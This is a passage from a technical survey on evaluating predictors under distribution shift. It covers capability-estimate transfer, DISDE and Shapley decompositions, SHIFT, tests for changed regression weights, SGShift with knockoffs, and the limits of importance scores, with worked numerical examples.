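A microphone failure in the vaccination recordings led software to assign 16.1% of speech segments to the wrong person. Correcting the speaker labels raised the correlation for that collection from 0.402 to 0.486. Without the correction, an evaluator might have attributed the lower correlation to the weights and missed the successful transfer.

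### What three collections can't establish

The study's confidence intervals treat the three collections as fixed, so they don't show how well the method would work on a fourth. If the three were a random sample of counselling programmes, with normally distributed results, a 95% prediction interval for the correlation in a fourth would run from about 0.20 to 0.84. They aren't a random sample, so even this interval may be too narrow.

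Some of the researchers' choices may also have made the results look slightly better. They tested prompt wordings against expert ratings on 30 conversations, ten from each collection. Under their automatic selection rule, they would have used six judges for the vaccination test, but they kept the same four throughout. Following the rule would have lowered the average from 0.523 to 0.495. More importantly, none of the conversations involved a real patient or parent with a real concern, so the results show that the weights carried over between training programmes, but not that they would carry over to practice.

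### Capability signals that transfer in one direction

The choice of source mattered much more in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer separate them. The study tested whether the way a model solves easy tasks predicts its performance on harder ones. A judge read two correct solutions to the same task and guessed which came from the more capable model.

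A calibration step turns these preferences into a capability estimate. The researchers start with reference models whose capability θ on harder tasks they already know. If the judge prefers model A to model B in w of n comparisons, the log odds are

ℓ = log[(w + 1) / (n − w + 1)]

For each benchmark, the researchers fit a slope k so that ℓ is approximately k(θ_A − θ_B) among the reference models. They then estimate a new model's capability as θ_reference + ℓ/k. For example, if the model wins 70 of 100 comparisons against a reference with θ = 0.5, ℓ is 0.83, and a slope of 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.5 + 0.83/0.8 ≈ 1.54. The researchers average these estimates over references and benchmarks, and pull the result towards the references' mean. They drop benchmarks with a zero or negative slope to keep reversed signals out of the estimate.

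The transfer test used solutions from one domain to predict capability in another. The table gives squared errors for the two agentic domains, in which models use tools over many steps. The baseline assigns every new model the average capability of the reference models.

| Capability to predict | Baseline | Own domain's solutions | Other agentic domain's solutions | Maths solutions | Science solutions |
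|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 2.52 | 1.59 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 1.16 | 0.94 |

Coding solutions predicted cybersecurity capability well, and vice versa. Both also predicted maths and science capability with errors between 0.08 and 0.31, about as well as those domains' own solutions (0.42 and 0.21). Maths and science solutions did not significantly beat the baseline at predicting coding and cybersecurity capability.

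The researchers refitted the slope to the reference models' capability in the target domain, so the experiment shows which signals stay informative after refitting, but not whether an old slope still works. Refitting can't help much if the source solutions contain too little relevant information.

Restricted range may be part of the reason. Two models can write nearly the same short answer to an easy science question, while their coding runs can differ in which files they read, which commands they try and how they recover from mistakes. In one science example, the judge preferred the longer derivation and missed an error in it. A preference for full derivations may have little to do with coding ability. But the agentic domains also differ from the others in subject matter, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

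It therefore makes sense to favour source tasks where the differences that matter in the target can appear. Evaluators also need to test transfer in the direction they intend to use, since successful transfer from coding to maths is only weak evidence of transfer from maths to coding.

Even a refitted slope can fail when the models change. For maths in early 2025, the method's average squared error was 0.24 for three conventional models but 6.20 for five of the first reasoning models. It underestimated the capability of those five by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Using older reference models can also increase the error. For science capability in early 2026, the error was 0.25 with references from late 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023.

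## Splitting a performance drop into changed inputs and changed relations

A predictor can do worse on new data because the mix of inputs has changed (covariate shift), because the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed (concept shift), or both. Reweighting the old data can often make up for covariate shift, while concept shift usually calls for new labels or new features. The size of the drop doesn't show how much each shift contributes, but Cai and colleagues estimate this with a method they call DISDE.

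### Three terms and a shared set of inputs

Let P be the source and Q the target, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one. R_P(x) is the average loss at input x in the source, and R_Q(x) is the average loss at the same input in the target. A difference between the two must come from the relation between inputs and outcomes, since the input is the same. But we can compare them only at inputs that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore average over an artificial distribution S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

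s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

Here p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x in the source and the target. The increase in loss is then the sum of three terms:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The letter after each E is the input distribution to average over. The first bracket changes only the inputs, from the source's mix to S. The second changes only the relation, and the third changes the inputs again, from S to the target's mix.

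Suppose 80% of benchmark tasks are easy and 20% are hard, and a predictor is wrong on 10% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. In deployment, 40% of tasks are easy and 60% are hard, and the error rates rise to 20% and 50%. For easy tasks, s is proportional to 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.267, and for hard tasks to 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.150. Dividing both by their sum makes S 64% easy tasks and 36% hard tasks.

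| Mix of tasks | Error rates | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 0.160 | – |
| S | Source | 0.208 | +0.048 |
| S | Target | 0.308 | +0.100 |
| Target | Target | 0.380 | +0.072 |

The average error rises by 0.22. The harder mix of tasks accounts for 0.048 + 0.072 = 0.120 of this, and the changed relation for 0.100.

S could also be, for example, proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x). It would then have 67% easy tasks, and the terms would be 0.040, 0.100 and 0.080. The relation term stays at 0.100 only because the error rate rose by ten points on both kinds of task. If it had risen by 20 points on hard tasks alone, the relation term would be 0.072 with the first S and 0.067 with the second. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice of S.

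With two kinds of task, counting is enough. With dozens of features, hardly any two runs have the same values, so the method uses a classifier:

1. Compute the average loss on labelled runs from the source and from the target.
2. Pool the inputs without their outcomes, and train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that an input came from the target.
3. Weight each source run by π(x) and each target run by 1 − π(x), so that both samples resemble S.
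4. Compute the two weighted average losses, and subtract neighbouring averages to get the three terms.

These weights are right when the two samples are the same size. If a share α of the pooled runs comes from the target, the weight for a source run is π(x) / [(1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x))], and the weight for a target run has the same denominator, with 1 − π(x) as the numerator.

In the example with equal samples, π is 0.4/1.2 = 1/3 for an easy task and 0.6/0.8 = 3/4 for a hard one. Weighting the source by π gives 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.267 for easy tasks and 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.150 for hard ones, the same proportions as before.

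The labelled target sample can be much smaller than the source sample, but not tiny. With 2,000 source runs and 200 target runs, the relation term of 0.100 would have a standard error of about 0.034, even if difficulty were the only feature that mattered.

### What each term suggests doing

If the first term is large, the source already contains the inputs that cause the drop, but in smaller numbers, so the evaluator can refit the predictor with more weight on them. If the second term, for the changed relation, is large, the source outcomes are misleading however they are weighted, so the evaluator should label target data or look for a feature that explains the change. If the third term is large, the drop comes from inputs that are rare or absent in the source, so the evaluator should collect and label more of them.

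Cai and colleagues tried this on census data, with a model that predicts whether a person has a job. They trained it on West Virginia data that left out education, and its accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland. Changed relations accounted for 6.29 percentage points of the drop, with a standard error of about 1, while the two input terms accounted for 0.78 and 1.35. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment but was missing from the data. When the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70% without any training data from Maryland. The diagnosis led to the right repair, but the researchers had left education out themselves, so they knew what to look for.

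The distinction between the two input terms is less useful. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. The third term was larger than the first (5.15 points versus 2.03), which suggests that new data is needed. However, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the split between these two terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

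A large relation term also doesn't show that any weight has changed sign. If random mistakes flip one target label in eight, the error rates in the example rise from 10% to 20% on easy tasks and from 40% to 42.5% on hard ones. These increases alone produce a relation term of 0.073. The term is a single number for the whole predictor, so identifying the features responsible requires another method, such as SGShift.

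The method also requires a loss that we can average over single examples. This rules out F1, as Cai and colleagues note, and AUC, which compares pairs of examples. To split the performance drop of a model that predicts whether a coding agent will succeed, an evaluator would need something like the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).

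### Dividing the change among several causes

DISDE treats all the inputs as one block. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides the change in loss more finely, among the separate mechanisms that generate the data. In a hospital, one mechanism might be the distribution of patients' ages and another the way vital signs depend on age. The method estimates what the loss would be if some mechanisms took their target form while the others kept their source form. Each mechanism's share is the average change in loss from switching it to its target form, taken over every order in which we could switch the mechanisms. These shares are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint gain among players, and they always add up to the total change in loss.

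Their linear example has two mechanisms: the distribution of a feature x, and the relation between x and the outcome y. The average of x moves from μ₁ to μ₂ while its variance stays at σ², and the slope of y on x goes from θ₁ to θ₂. The predictor is φx and the loss is the squared error. With a slope of θ and an average of μ, the expected loss is (θ − φ)²(σ² + μ²) plus a constant for noise. Averaging over the two possible orders gives

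share of the inputs = ½(μ₂² − μ₁²)[(θ₁ − φ)² + (θ₂ − φ)²]

share of the relation = [σ² + ½(μ₁² + μ₂²)][(θ₂ − φ)² − (θ₁ − φ)²]

Suppose σ² = 1, the average of x rises from 1 to 3, and the slope falls from 1 to 0.5. The predictor has φ = 1, so its slope was correct in the source. The loss rises by 0.25 × (1 + 9) = 2.5. If the inputs change first, they add nothing, because the predictor's slope is still correct, and the relation then adds all 2.5. If the relation changes first, it adds 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5, and the inputs then add 2.0. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley shares of 1.0 for the inputs and 1.5 for the relation. The new inputs don't raise the loss on their own, but they greatly increase the loss caused by a wrong slope. How much of that joint effect to attribute to the inputs is a matter of convention.

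The method needs a causal graph showing which variables directly affect which others. Zhang and colleagues show why with two cases in which the loss rises by the same amount. In the first, x causes y and the distribution of x shifts, so the whole increase is attributed to x. In the second, y causes x and the distribution of y shifts, so the whole increase is attributed to y. In general, it isn't possible to tell from the data alone which case applies.

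For coding agents, the direction of some causal arrows is fairly clear, since a user's complaint usually follows a bad result. Other arrows could point either way, since an agent may fail because it skipped the tests, or skip them because it was already failing. With 24 features and an outcome, an evaluator would also have 2²⁵ (about 34 million) sets of mechanisms to evaluate, and would have to group the features or approximate.

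In their hospital study, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the Midwestern United States and applied it to four in the South, using only 250 southern patients. The Brier score worsened by 0.0366, and the change in ages accounted for 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%. They had removed older patients from the Midwestern data, so this result mostly confirms a shift they created. Training on additional older patients closed 36.6% of the gap.

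### Looking for the groups that lose most

An average can hide a large drop in performance for one group of cases. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) looks for such groups with a method called SHIFT. The evaluator first sets a minimum group size and the largest acceptable rise in loss. SHIFT then tests whether changed inputs have raised loss by more than that amount in any group above the minimum size, and runs a separate test for a changed relation. It uses one part of the data to find the worst-looking group and the rest to test it, so that a group that looks bad by chance doesn't count as evidence.

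If a test finds such a group, a further stage tests whether a change in just a few variables could explain the loss. SHIFT flags a variable when the data fail to rule it out as an explanation. Small samples rule out very little, so a long list of flagged variables may only mean that there wasn't enough data. SHIFT can also miss real losses. In a simulation with thousands of data points, it detected a changed relation in a subgroup in 56% of attempts, compared with 26% and 6% for two older tests.

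One real example is a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. When Singh and colleagues moved it from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1% overall but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT's leading explanation for both the changed inputs and the changed relation was the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, the test no longer found a significant loss from changed inputs in any group.

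Features of agent runs can have the same problem. For example, when o3 marked misunderstandings, it could see the user's reply only in real sessions.

### Labels, assumptions and where the methods have been tried

| | Cai and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Two input terms and one relation term | A share for each mechanism | Groups with large losses and possible explanations |
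| Outcome labels | Source and target | Source and target | Source and target |
| Overlap | Some inputs in common | Every target value must be possible in the source | Each group must be large enough in both |
| Main assumptions | A good classifier of source against target | Known causal graph, all variables observed, mechanisms change independently | Good estimates of loss, and a sensible group size and tolerance |

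The methods can divide the same change differently. SHIFT always changes the inputs first and the relation second, so on the linear example it would assign 0 to the inputs and 2.5 to the relation, whereas the Shapley shares are 1.0 and 1.5. On the easy and hard tasks, all three methods give 0.12 and 0.10 because the error rate rose equally on both. Evaluators who report a split should say which convention they used.

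All three methods also assume that the labelled target cases represent the rest, which is doubtful for the few real coding segments that have a survival label. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, show how badly estimates can fail when the labelled cases are not representative. They study language models that answer surveys in place of consumers, and they correct the models' average answer with answers from some real people. In simulations where people's willingness to respond depended on what their answer would have been, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time.

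Tigre and Souto also adapt DISDE to these panels of simulated consumers, which can misrepresent who the consumers are or how they would answer. In data from a US election survey, they found that the models' answers did not track real ones in some subgroups. The original DISDE experiments used census tables and satellite images, and Zhang and colleagues used tables and images. Singh and colleagues used mainly tables, but also ran one trial on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. None of these studies splits the performance drop of a predictor that moves from a language model's benchmark runs to its real use.

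### Where source and target do not overlap

No method can compare relations at inputs that occur in only one dataset. Suppose every benchmark run has a single user message, while most real sessions have several, and the predictor is wrong on 40% of these multi-message sessions. If it would also have been wrong on 40% of multi-message benchmark runs, only the inputs have changed, but if it would have been wrong on 10% of them, the relation has changed too. The data fit both possibilities equally well, and collecting more single-message runs wouldn't help distinguish them.

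The method still produces a number when the source data has no examples of some target inputs. When Cai and colleagues trained the employment model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone, accuracy fell by about 17.4 points, and the method attributed 17.2 of those to the third term. This was correct, because they had designed the test so that only the inputs changed. But the method would have attributed the loss to the same term even if the relation had changed for older people, since the source had no older people for comparison.

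Thin overlap is harder to notice. Suppose 99% of benchmark runs but only 5% of real sessions have a single message. Single-message runs then make up 83% of the shared distribution S. A relation term near zero would mostly describe that 5% of real use and provide little information about the other 95%.

Tigre and Souto suggest two checks. One is the effective sample size,

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

where wᵢ is the weight that makes source case i count as often as such cases occur in the target. In the example with easy and hard tasks the weights are 0.5 and 3, so 1,000 source runs are worth 500. Tigre and Souto advise giving up if the effective size is below 1% of the actual size. The other check is the AUC of the classifier that separates source from target, which is 0.70 in this example. They advise giving up above 0.95, whatever the effective sample size. That second check matters because a classifier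 that recognises every source case with equal certainty gives them all the same tiny weight, and equal weights produce the largest possible effective size. Both thresholds are rules of thumb.

A classifier given the full text would probably exceed 0.95 on most language-model data, because benchmark prompts have a recognisable format. The evaluator can improve the overlap by restricting the classifier to a few features, such as request length, but the relation term can then include the effects of anything those features leave out.

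Cai and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with satellite images. An ordinary classifier lost 7.4 points of accuracy on newer images, none of it from a changed relation. A classifier trained to make its internal features for old and new images hard to tell apart lost 7.0 points, 5.3 of them from a changed relation. This training had mostly moved the loss from changed inputs to a changed relation.

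Unlike census researchers, evaluators of language models can create new source data, for instance with simulated users. This makes the comparison possible, although it is only as good as the simulation.

### Finding what the benchmarks leave out

*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) offers a search tool that can help evaluators see what existing benchmarks lack before they build new tasks. The tool needs neither outcome labels nor deployment data. The evaluator describes an intended use in a few words. A language model then writes three sample test questions for that use in different formats, and the tool searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites for ones with similar embeddings. A language-model judge removes the obviously irrelevant results. A search takes about five seconds.

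To check the results, ten practitioners in language technology judged the relevance of the top 20 items for each of 71 uses, with three people judging each item, for a total of 4,260 judgments. Relevant items counted as 1, partially relevant ones as 0.5 and irrelevant ones as 0. The averages were 0.96 for subjects such as law, 0.80 for skills, 0.74 for everyday applications and 0.70 for new uses that practitioners had suggested. The first three averages are inflated because the researchers had picked the ten uses in each of those groups with the highest scores from their automatic judge.

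For uses that already have a dedicated benchmark, practitioners gave an average score of 0.58, while the automatic judge gave 0.88. The practitioners also agreed weakly with each other (kappa between 0.10 and 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), though most of their disagreements were about whether an item was relevant or partially relevant.

Small changes to a query reveal large gaps in coverage. When the query asked for writing a function in Python, the automatic judge rated 87% of the retrieved items relevant, compared with 74% for C++, 35% for JavaScript, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A plain keyword search showed the same trends, so the gap probably lies in the benchmarks rather than the tool. A weight fitted on such benchmarks may depend almost entirely on Python examples, in which case the data can't show whether it holds for Go.

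The relation may not carry over even when evaluators find relevant items. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on dedicated benchmarks and again on the items their tool retrieved. Some models that ranked at the top on a multiple-choice test about the Hindu religion ranked almost last on passage-completion items about the same subject. The tool also can't measure how common a use is. A shortage of Go tasks matters only if people ask for Go, which evaluators have to learn from records of real use.

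## Finding which features changed weight

To find which features are responsible for a large relation term, an evaluator can start by fitting the same model separately to the source and target data and comparing each feature's two weights.

### Testing the difference between two weights

If b₁ and b₂ are the two weights and se₁ and se₂ their standard errors, the test statistic is

z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(se₁² + se₂²)

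Suppose skipping tests has a weight of −0.90 (standard error 0.15) on a benchmark and −0.35 (standard error 0.25) in deployment. The difference is −0.55, its standard error is √(0.0225 + 0.0625) = 0.29, and z is −1.89. The difference is not quite significant at the 5% level, which requires a z beyond ±1.96.

Taken separately, the benchmark weight is six standard errors from zero and the deployment weight only 1.4. This isn't enough to conclude that the feature matters on the benchmark and not in deployment, because that requires a significant difference between the two weights. Gelman (2005), in *The difference*, describes drawing such conclusions from separate significance tests as a common mistake in applied research. Another mistake is to use the wrong standard error for the difference. According to Paternoster, Brame and colleagues (1998), in *Using the Correct Statistical Test for the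 Equality of Regression Coefficients*, criminologists had often used one that was too small, so they found differences too easily. Averaging the squared standard errors instead of adding them, for instance, would change the test statistic here from −1.89 to −2.67.

The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.02 to +1.12, so the data don't show that the weight stayed the same either. *Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) treats stability as a claim that needs evidence. The evaluator decides how large a difference would be harmless, then tests whether the true difference is smaller. For a single weight and a tolerance of 0.30, the usual test requires the 90% interval to lie between −0.30 and +0.30. Here it runs from 0.07 to 1.03, so the test doesn't establish stability. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 0.55, the evaluator would need nearly four times as many labelled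 deployment cases.

### The same test in one model

An equivalent approach is to pool the data and let D be 0 for source cases and 1 for target cases:

score = b + wx + aD + d(x × D)

The weight on x is w in the source and w + d in the target, so d is the change. In the example, d is +0.55 with the same standard error of 0.29. The product x × D is an interaction term, and its p-value tests the difference between the two weights, as The Analysis Factor's *To Compare Regression Coefficients, Include an Interaction Term* explains.

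With several features, the pooled logistic model reproduces the two separate fits only if each feature has its own interaction term. If only test-skipping has one, the model forces every other weight to be equal in both datasets, and d may reflect a change in the weight of a correlated feature such as thin debugging. The model also needs the term aD, because without it the interaction terms would reflect part of any change in the overall success rate.

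### When all the weights shrink together

Logistic weights can also change when the features' effects on the outcome haven't. Long (2009), in *Group comparisons in logit and probit using predicted probabilities*, explains this using a hidden score, which is βx plus a constant and random variation with standard deviation σ. The outcome is a success when the score is above zero. We never observe the score, so the software sets the random variation to a fixed amount, and the weight it reports is proportional to β/σ. If σ is twice as large in deployment because outcomes depend more on unmeasured factors, every weight halves even though each β is the same.

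The smaller weights are still the right ones for forecasting, but reporting that 24 separate features had changed would be misleading. Long recommends comparing predicted probabilities instead. In his data on biochemists, men with 15 articles had a 23% chance of getting tenure in a given year, compared with 14% for women, a clearly significant difference. With seven articles, the gap was only 1.6 percentage points and not significant. The result therefore depends on the feature values at which we compare the groups and, as with Δ, on the overall success rate.

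A uniform change is easy to recognise in a table of weights because every weight is multiplied by the same factor. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth over multiple complete cycles of IVF treatment* updates a fertility model once by multiplying every weight by about 0.74 and once by refitting each weight freely. Refitting didn't change all the weights by the same factor. The weight for injecting sperm directly into the egg instead of using standard IVF went from 0.216 to −0.006, and the weight for male infertility went from −0.101 to +0.051. Both weights started close to zero, so we need their standard errors to judge whether these are real reversals.

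### Many features, one scale

An evaluator who tests 24 features at the 5% level should expect 1.2 false alarms if no weights have changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by 24, which raises the required z-score to about 3.08. The stricter threshold makes any false alarm unlikely but also misses many real changes.

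A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the selected features. For a target rate q, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than its rank times q/m, and selects every feature up to that point. Suppose the four smallest of 24 p-values are 0.0005, 0.003, 0.006 and 0.03, the rest are above 0.10, and q is 10%. The first four limits are 0.0042, 0.0083, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so the procedure selects three features, where Bonferroni would select one. Ma, Cai and Li (2018), in *Global and Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Logistic Regression Models*, developed versions for logistic regressions with very many features, including versions for comparing two regressions.

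A feature's weight also depends on the units the feature is measured in. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) simulated a shift by recording people's body weight in pounds instead of kilograms in some years of a health survey. A regression weight per pound is less than half the regression weight per kilogram, so a test that doesn't account for the units could easily show a change in the regression weight.

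Standardising each dataset by its own standard deviation creates the same problem. For example, each extra step might lower the score by 0.02 in both datasets, while the standard deviation of run length is 10 steps in one and 40 in the other. The standardised weights would then be −0.20 and −0.80. The evaluator should therefore apply the source's mean and standard deviation to both datasets. A common scale matters even more when the method penalises large weights, because the penalty depends on the units.

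### SGShift: keeping the old model and fitting a correction

Separate fits work poorly when there are many features and few target labels. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, propose a method called SGShift that leaves the source model as it is and estimates only what has to be added to it:

target score = h(x) + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₖxₖ

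Here h(x) is the source model's score, and the δs are corrections fitted on labelled target data. The fit minimises the average prediction loss plus λ(|δ₁| + … + |δₖ|), an L1 penalty that sets many corrections to exactly zero. If the source model is a logistic regression with a weight of −0.90 on skipping tests, and the weight that best fits the target data is −0.35, δ is +0.55 before the penalty shrinks it. In this case, δ is the interaction term from the pooled model. But h can also be a decision tree or any other model that has no single weight per feature.

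The number of changed features matters much more than the number of candidates. Under standard conditions, the total squared error of the corrections grows in proportion to

a × log(K) / n

where a is the number of features that really changed, K the number of candidates and n the number of target cases. Going from 24 candidates to 240 multiplies this by only 1.7, while doubling a doubles it. A correction of zero isn't evidence that a weight is unchanged, though, since the penalty also removes real changes that are too small to pay for themselves.

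A poor source model can make weights appear to change when they haven't. If the model gives run length too little weight on the benchmark, the correction will add weight to it, although the relation is the same in both datasets. A variant called SGShift-A fits two corrections at once, one shared by source and target and one for the target only. It penalises the shared correction less, so that correction should absorb the errors that the model makes on both datasets.

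### Knockoffs as fake competitors

The L1 penalty also selects some features by chance. Another variant, SGShift-K, limits how often this happens by using knockoffs, which *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced for linear regression. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature, made without using the outcome. A feature counts as a discovery only if it scores clearly higher than its copy.

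The copy must have the same correlations with the other features as the original. Suppose agents skip tests in 80% of runs with thin debugging and in 10% of the others. To make a knockoff of test-skipping, we randomly draw "yes" or "no" for each run, with an 80% or 10% chance of "yes" depending on its debugging. If we used the same chance for every run, the real feature could predict the outcome better than its copy merely because it is correlated with debugging. The knockoff of thin debugging must then depend on both the real and the knockoff test-skipping columns. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) shows that drawing the copies one after another in this way gives valid knockoffs however the features relate to the outcome, provided we know how the features are distributed. Evaluators can often estimate that distribution well, because doing so requires no outcome labels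 and unlabelled deployment runs are plentiful.

SGShift-K fits corrections for the real and fake features together and computes

W = |δ of the real feature| − |δ of its knockoff|

For a feature with no real change, W should be positive or negative with equal probability. Large negative values therefore show roughly how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The stricter version of the rule, knockoff+, selects all features with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

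(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Suppose q is 20% and eight of 24 features have non-zero values of W: 0.62, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.37, 0.33, −0.08 and 0.07. At t = 0.33 the ratio is 1/6, or 17%, so the rule selects six features. At t = 0.07 it is 2/7, or 29%, which is above the 20% limit.

If only the first four values had been positive, the ratio could not have fallen below 1/4, and the rule would have selected nothing. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) describes this limitation of the method, which must select at least 1/q features or none in a single run. At q = 10% the minimum is ten, so the method is poorly suited to a list of 24 features of which three changed. The paper also notes that strongly correlated features can force the knockoffs to resemble the originals so closely that the sign of W becomes very noisy.

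Knockoffs are also random, so a second draw can give a different selection. SGShift-K therefore uses the method of *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) to combine several draws. The guarantee by Lyu and colleagues assumes that features whose weights haven't changed have an equal chance of either sign. This assumption calls for some caution, because Candès and colleagues prove the equal chance for features that carry no further information about the outcome, and a feature whose weight hasn't changed may carry a lot.

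### How well SGShift finds changed features

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on three medical datasets with 30 to 64 features each. The first is used to predict the readmission of diabetes patients, with ordinary admissions as the source and emergency admissions as the target. The second is used to predict hospitalisation with COVID-19 before and after the Omicron variant appeared. The third, SUPPORT2, concerns the hospital costs of seriously ill patients, and the shift is from patients who survived to patients who died in hospital.

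Nobody knows which relations changed when the outcomes are real, so the researchers kept the real features and simulated the outcomes. They fitted one model to generate outcomes, changed its dependence on randomly chosen features in the target, and trained a second model on the simulated source data. In the table, "matched" means both models were of the same type, such as two decision trees, and "mismatched" means the types differed, so the source model was misspecified.

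AUC here is the chance that a method ranks a changed feature above an unchanged one. Diff and WhyShift both train separate models on source and target and analyse where their predictions differ, and the SHAP baseline compares how much each feature contributes to the two models' predictions. These are the results when only a few features changed:

| | Diff | WhyShift | SHAP | SGShift | SGShift-A | SGShift-K |
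|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, matched | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Diabetes, mismatched | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| COVID-19, matched | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| COVID-19, mismatched | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SUPPORT2, matched | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| SUPPORT2, mismatched | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

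SGShift-K is the best method in every row, and its score drops by only 0.01 to 0.04 when the source model is misspecified. SGShift-A is designed to handle misspecification, but in the mismatched tests it beats plain SGShift by only 0.02 on two datasets and scores 0.05 lower on the third. When more than 60% of the features change, SGShift-K still scores between 0.82 and 0.95. Under the same condition, the SHAP baseline beats plain SGShift on COVID-19 (0.86 against 0.80 in the matched case).

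A method can rank the changed features well and still fail to select most of them. When few features had changed, SGShift-K with the formal false-discovery control found 91% of them on SUPPORT2 with a mismatched model but only 21% on diabetes. False discoveries averaged 5% or less in all tests with few changes and reached 15% in one test with many.

The results for small samples are encouraging. On SUPPORT2, SGShift-K found more than half of the changed features with 100 target cases and over 85% with 500, when the researchers allowed it to wrongly flag 5% of the unchanged ones. But the outcome in SUPPORT2 is a cost, which gives more information per case than a success or failure does. Some of the simulated changes were also very large. In one extra test they had a size of 3, which multiplies the odds by 20 in a logistic model, while a change of 0.55 multiplies them by 1.7.

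On the real outcomes, SGShift recovered 90% of the lost performance by correcting fewer than a third of the features, while reweighting the source data to match the target inputs recovered at most 15%. For COVID-19, the most important correction reduced the weight of respiratory failure after Omicron, which fits the medical evidence that the variant affected the lungs less. Lyu and colleagues caution that a short correction can restore performance even when many relations have changed. They tested SGShift only on tabular data, not on predictors for language models.

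### Why importance scores are a poor substitute

Evaluators often report importance scores instead of weights, and these can change when only the inputs have changed. Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error after shuffling one feature's values among the cases. For a linear model fitted by least squares, a theorem in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) implies that the average rise per case is

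2 × w² × Var(x)

Suppose each extra step lowers the predicted chance of success by one percentage point, so w is −0.01. If run lengths have a standard deviation of 10 steps, the importance is 0.02. If the standard deviation is 30 steps in deployment, the importance is nine times as large, at 0.18, although the weight is the same. Because the formula squares w, the importance does not change if refitting the model moves the weight from −0.01 to +0.01. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that when features are correlated, a feature with no effect can keep a non-zero importance however large the test set is.

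SHAP values divide a single prediction among the features, in the same way that Shapley values divide a change in loss among its causes. For a linear model with unrelated features, the share of feature 1 is w₁(x₁ − μ₁), where μ₁ is its average. This share changes if the average does. *Explanation Shift* (2023) points out that it can also change when the features become correlated, even if each keeps its own distribution. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the version of SHAP that takes correlations into account gives feature 1

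w₁x₁ + ½ρ(w₂x₁ − w₁x₂)

Suppose w₁ is 0 and w₂ is 1, so the model doesn't use feature 1. The SHAP value of feature 1 is 0 when the two features are unrelated and 0.4x₁ when their correlation is 0.8, even though neither the model nor the outcome has changed.

This sensitivity is useful for monitoring whether a model is receiving unfamiliar inputs. *ShapShift* (2026) similarly attributes changes in a fixed model's average prediction to shifts in how common certain subgroups are. But SHAP values from a fixed source model don't use target outcomes, so they can't show that the relation between a feature and the outcome has changed.

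### An order of checks for a few hundred cases

An evaluator may have plenty of benchmark data but only 300 labelled deployment cases. If half of those cases succeed and half have a given feature, the standard error of that feature's deployment weight is about 0.23. If only 10% have the feature, the standard error is about 0.38, and correlation with other features makes it larger. It therefore makes sense to look for simpler explanations before testing individual weights.

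1. Check the measurement. According to *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025), an apparent shift in a feature can come from a fault in the data pipeline or a changed definition as well as from people's behaviour. If a language model marks the features, the evaluator can run it again on both datasets with the same instructions and the same information, for example by hiding users' replies. A gap between the weights that disappears after this counts against a real change.

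2. Compare similar inputs. Refit the benchmark weights on cases that resemble the deployment cases in size and type. If the weight moves to its deployment value, the likely cause is a curved relation and a different mix of inputs.

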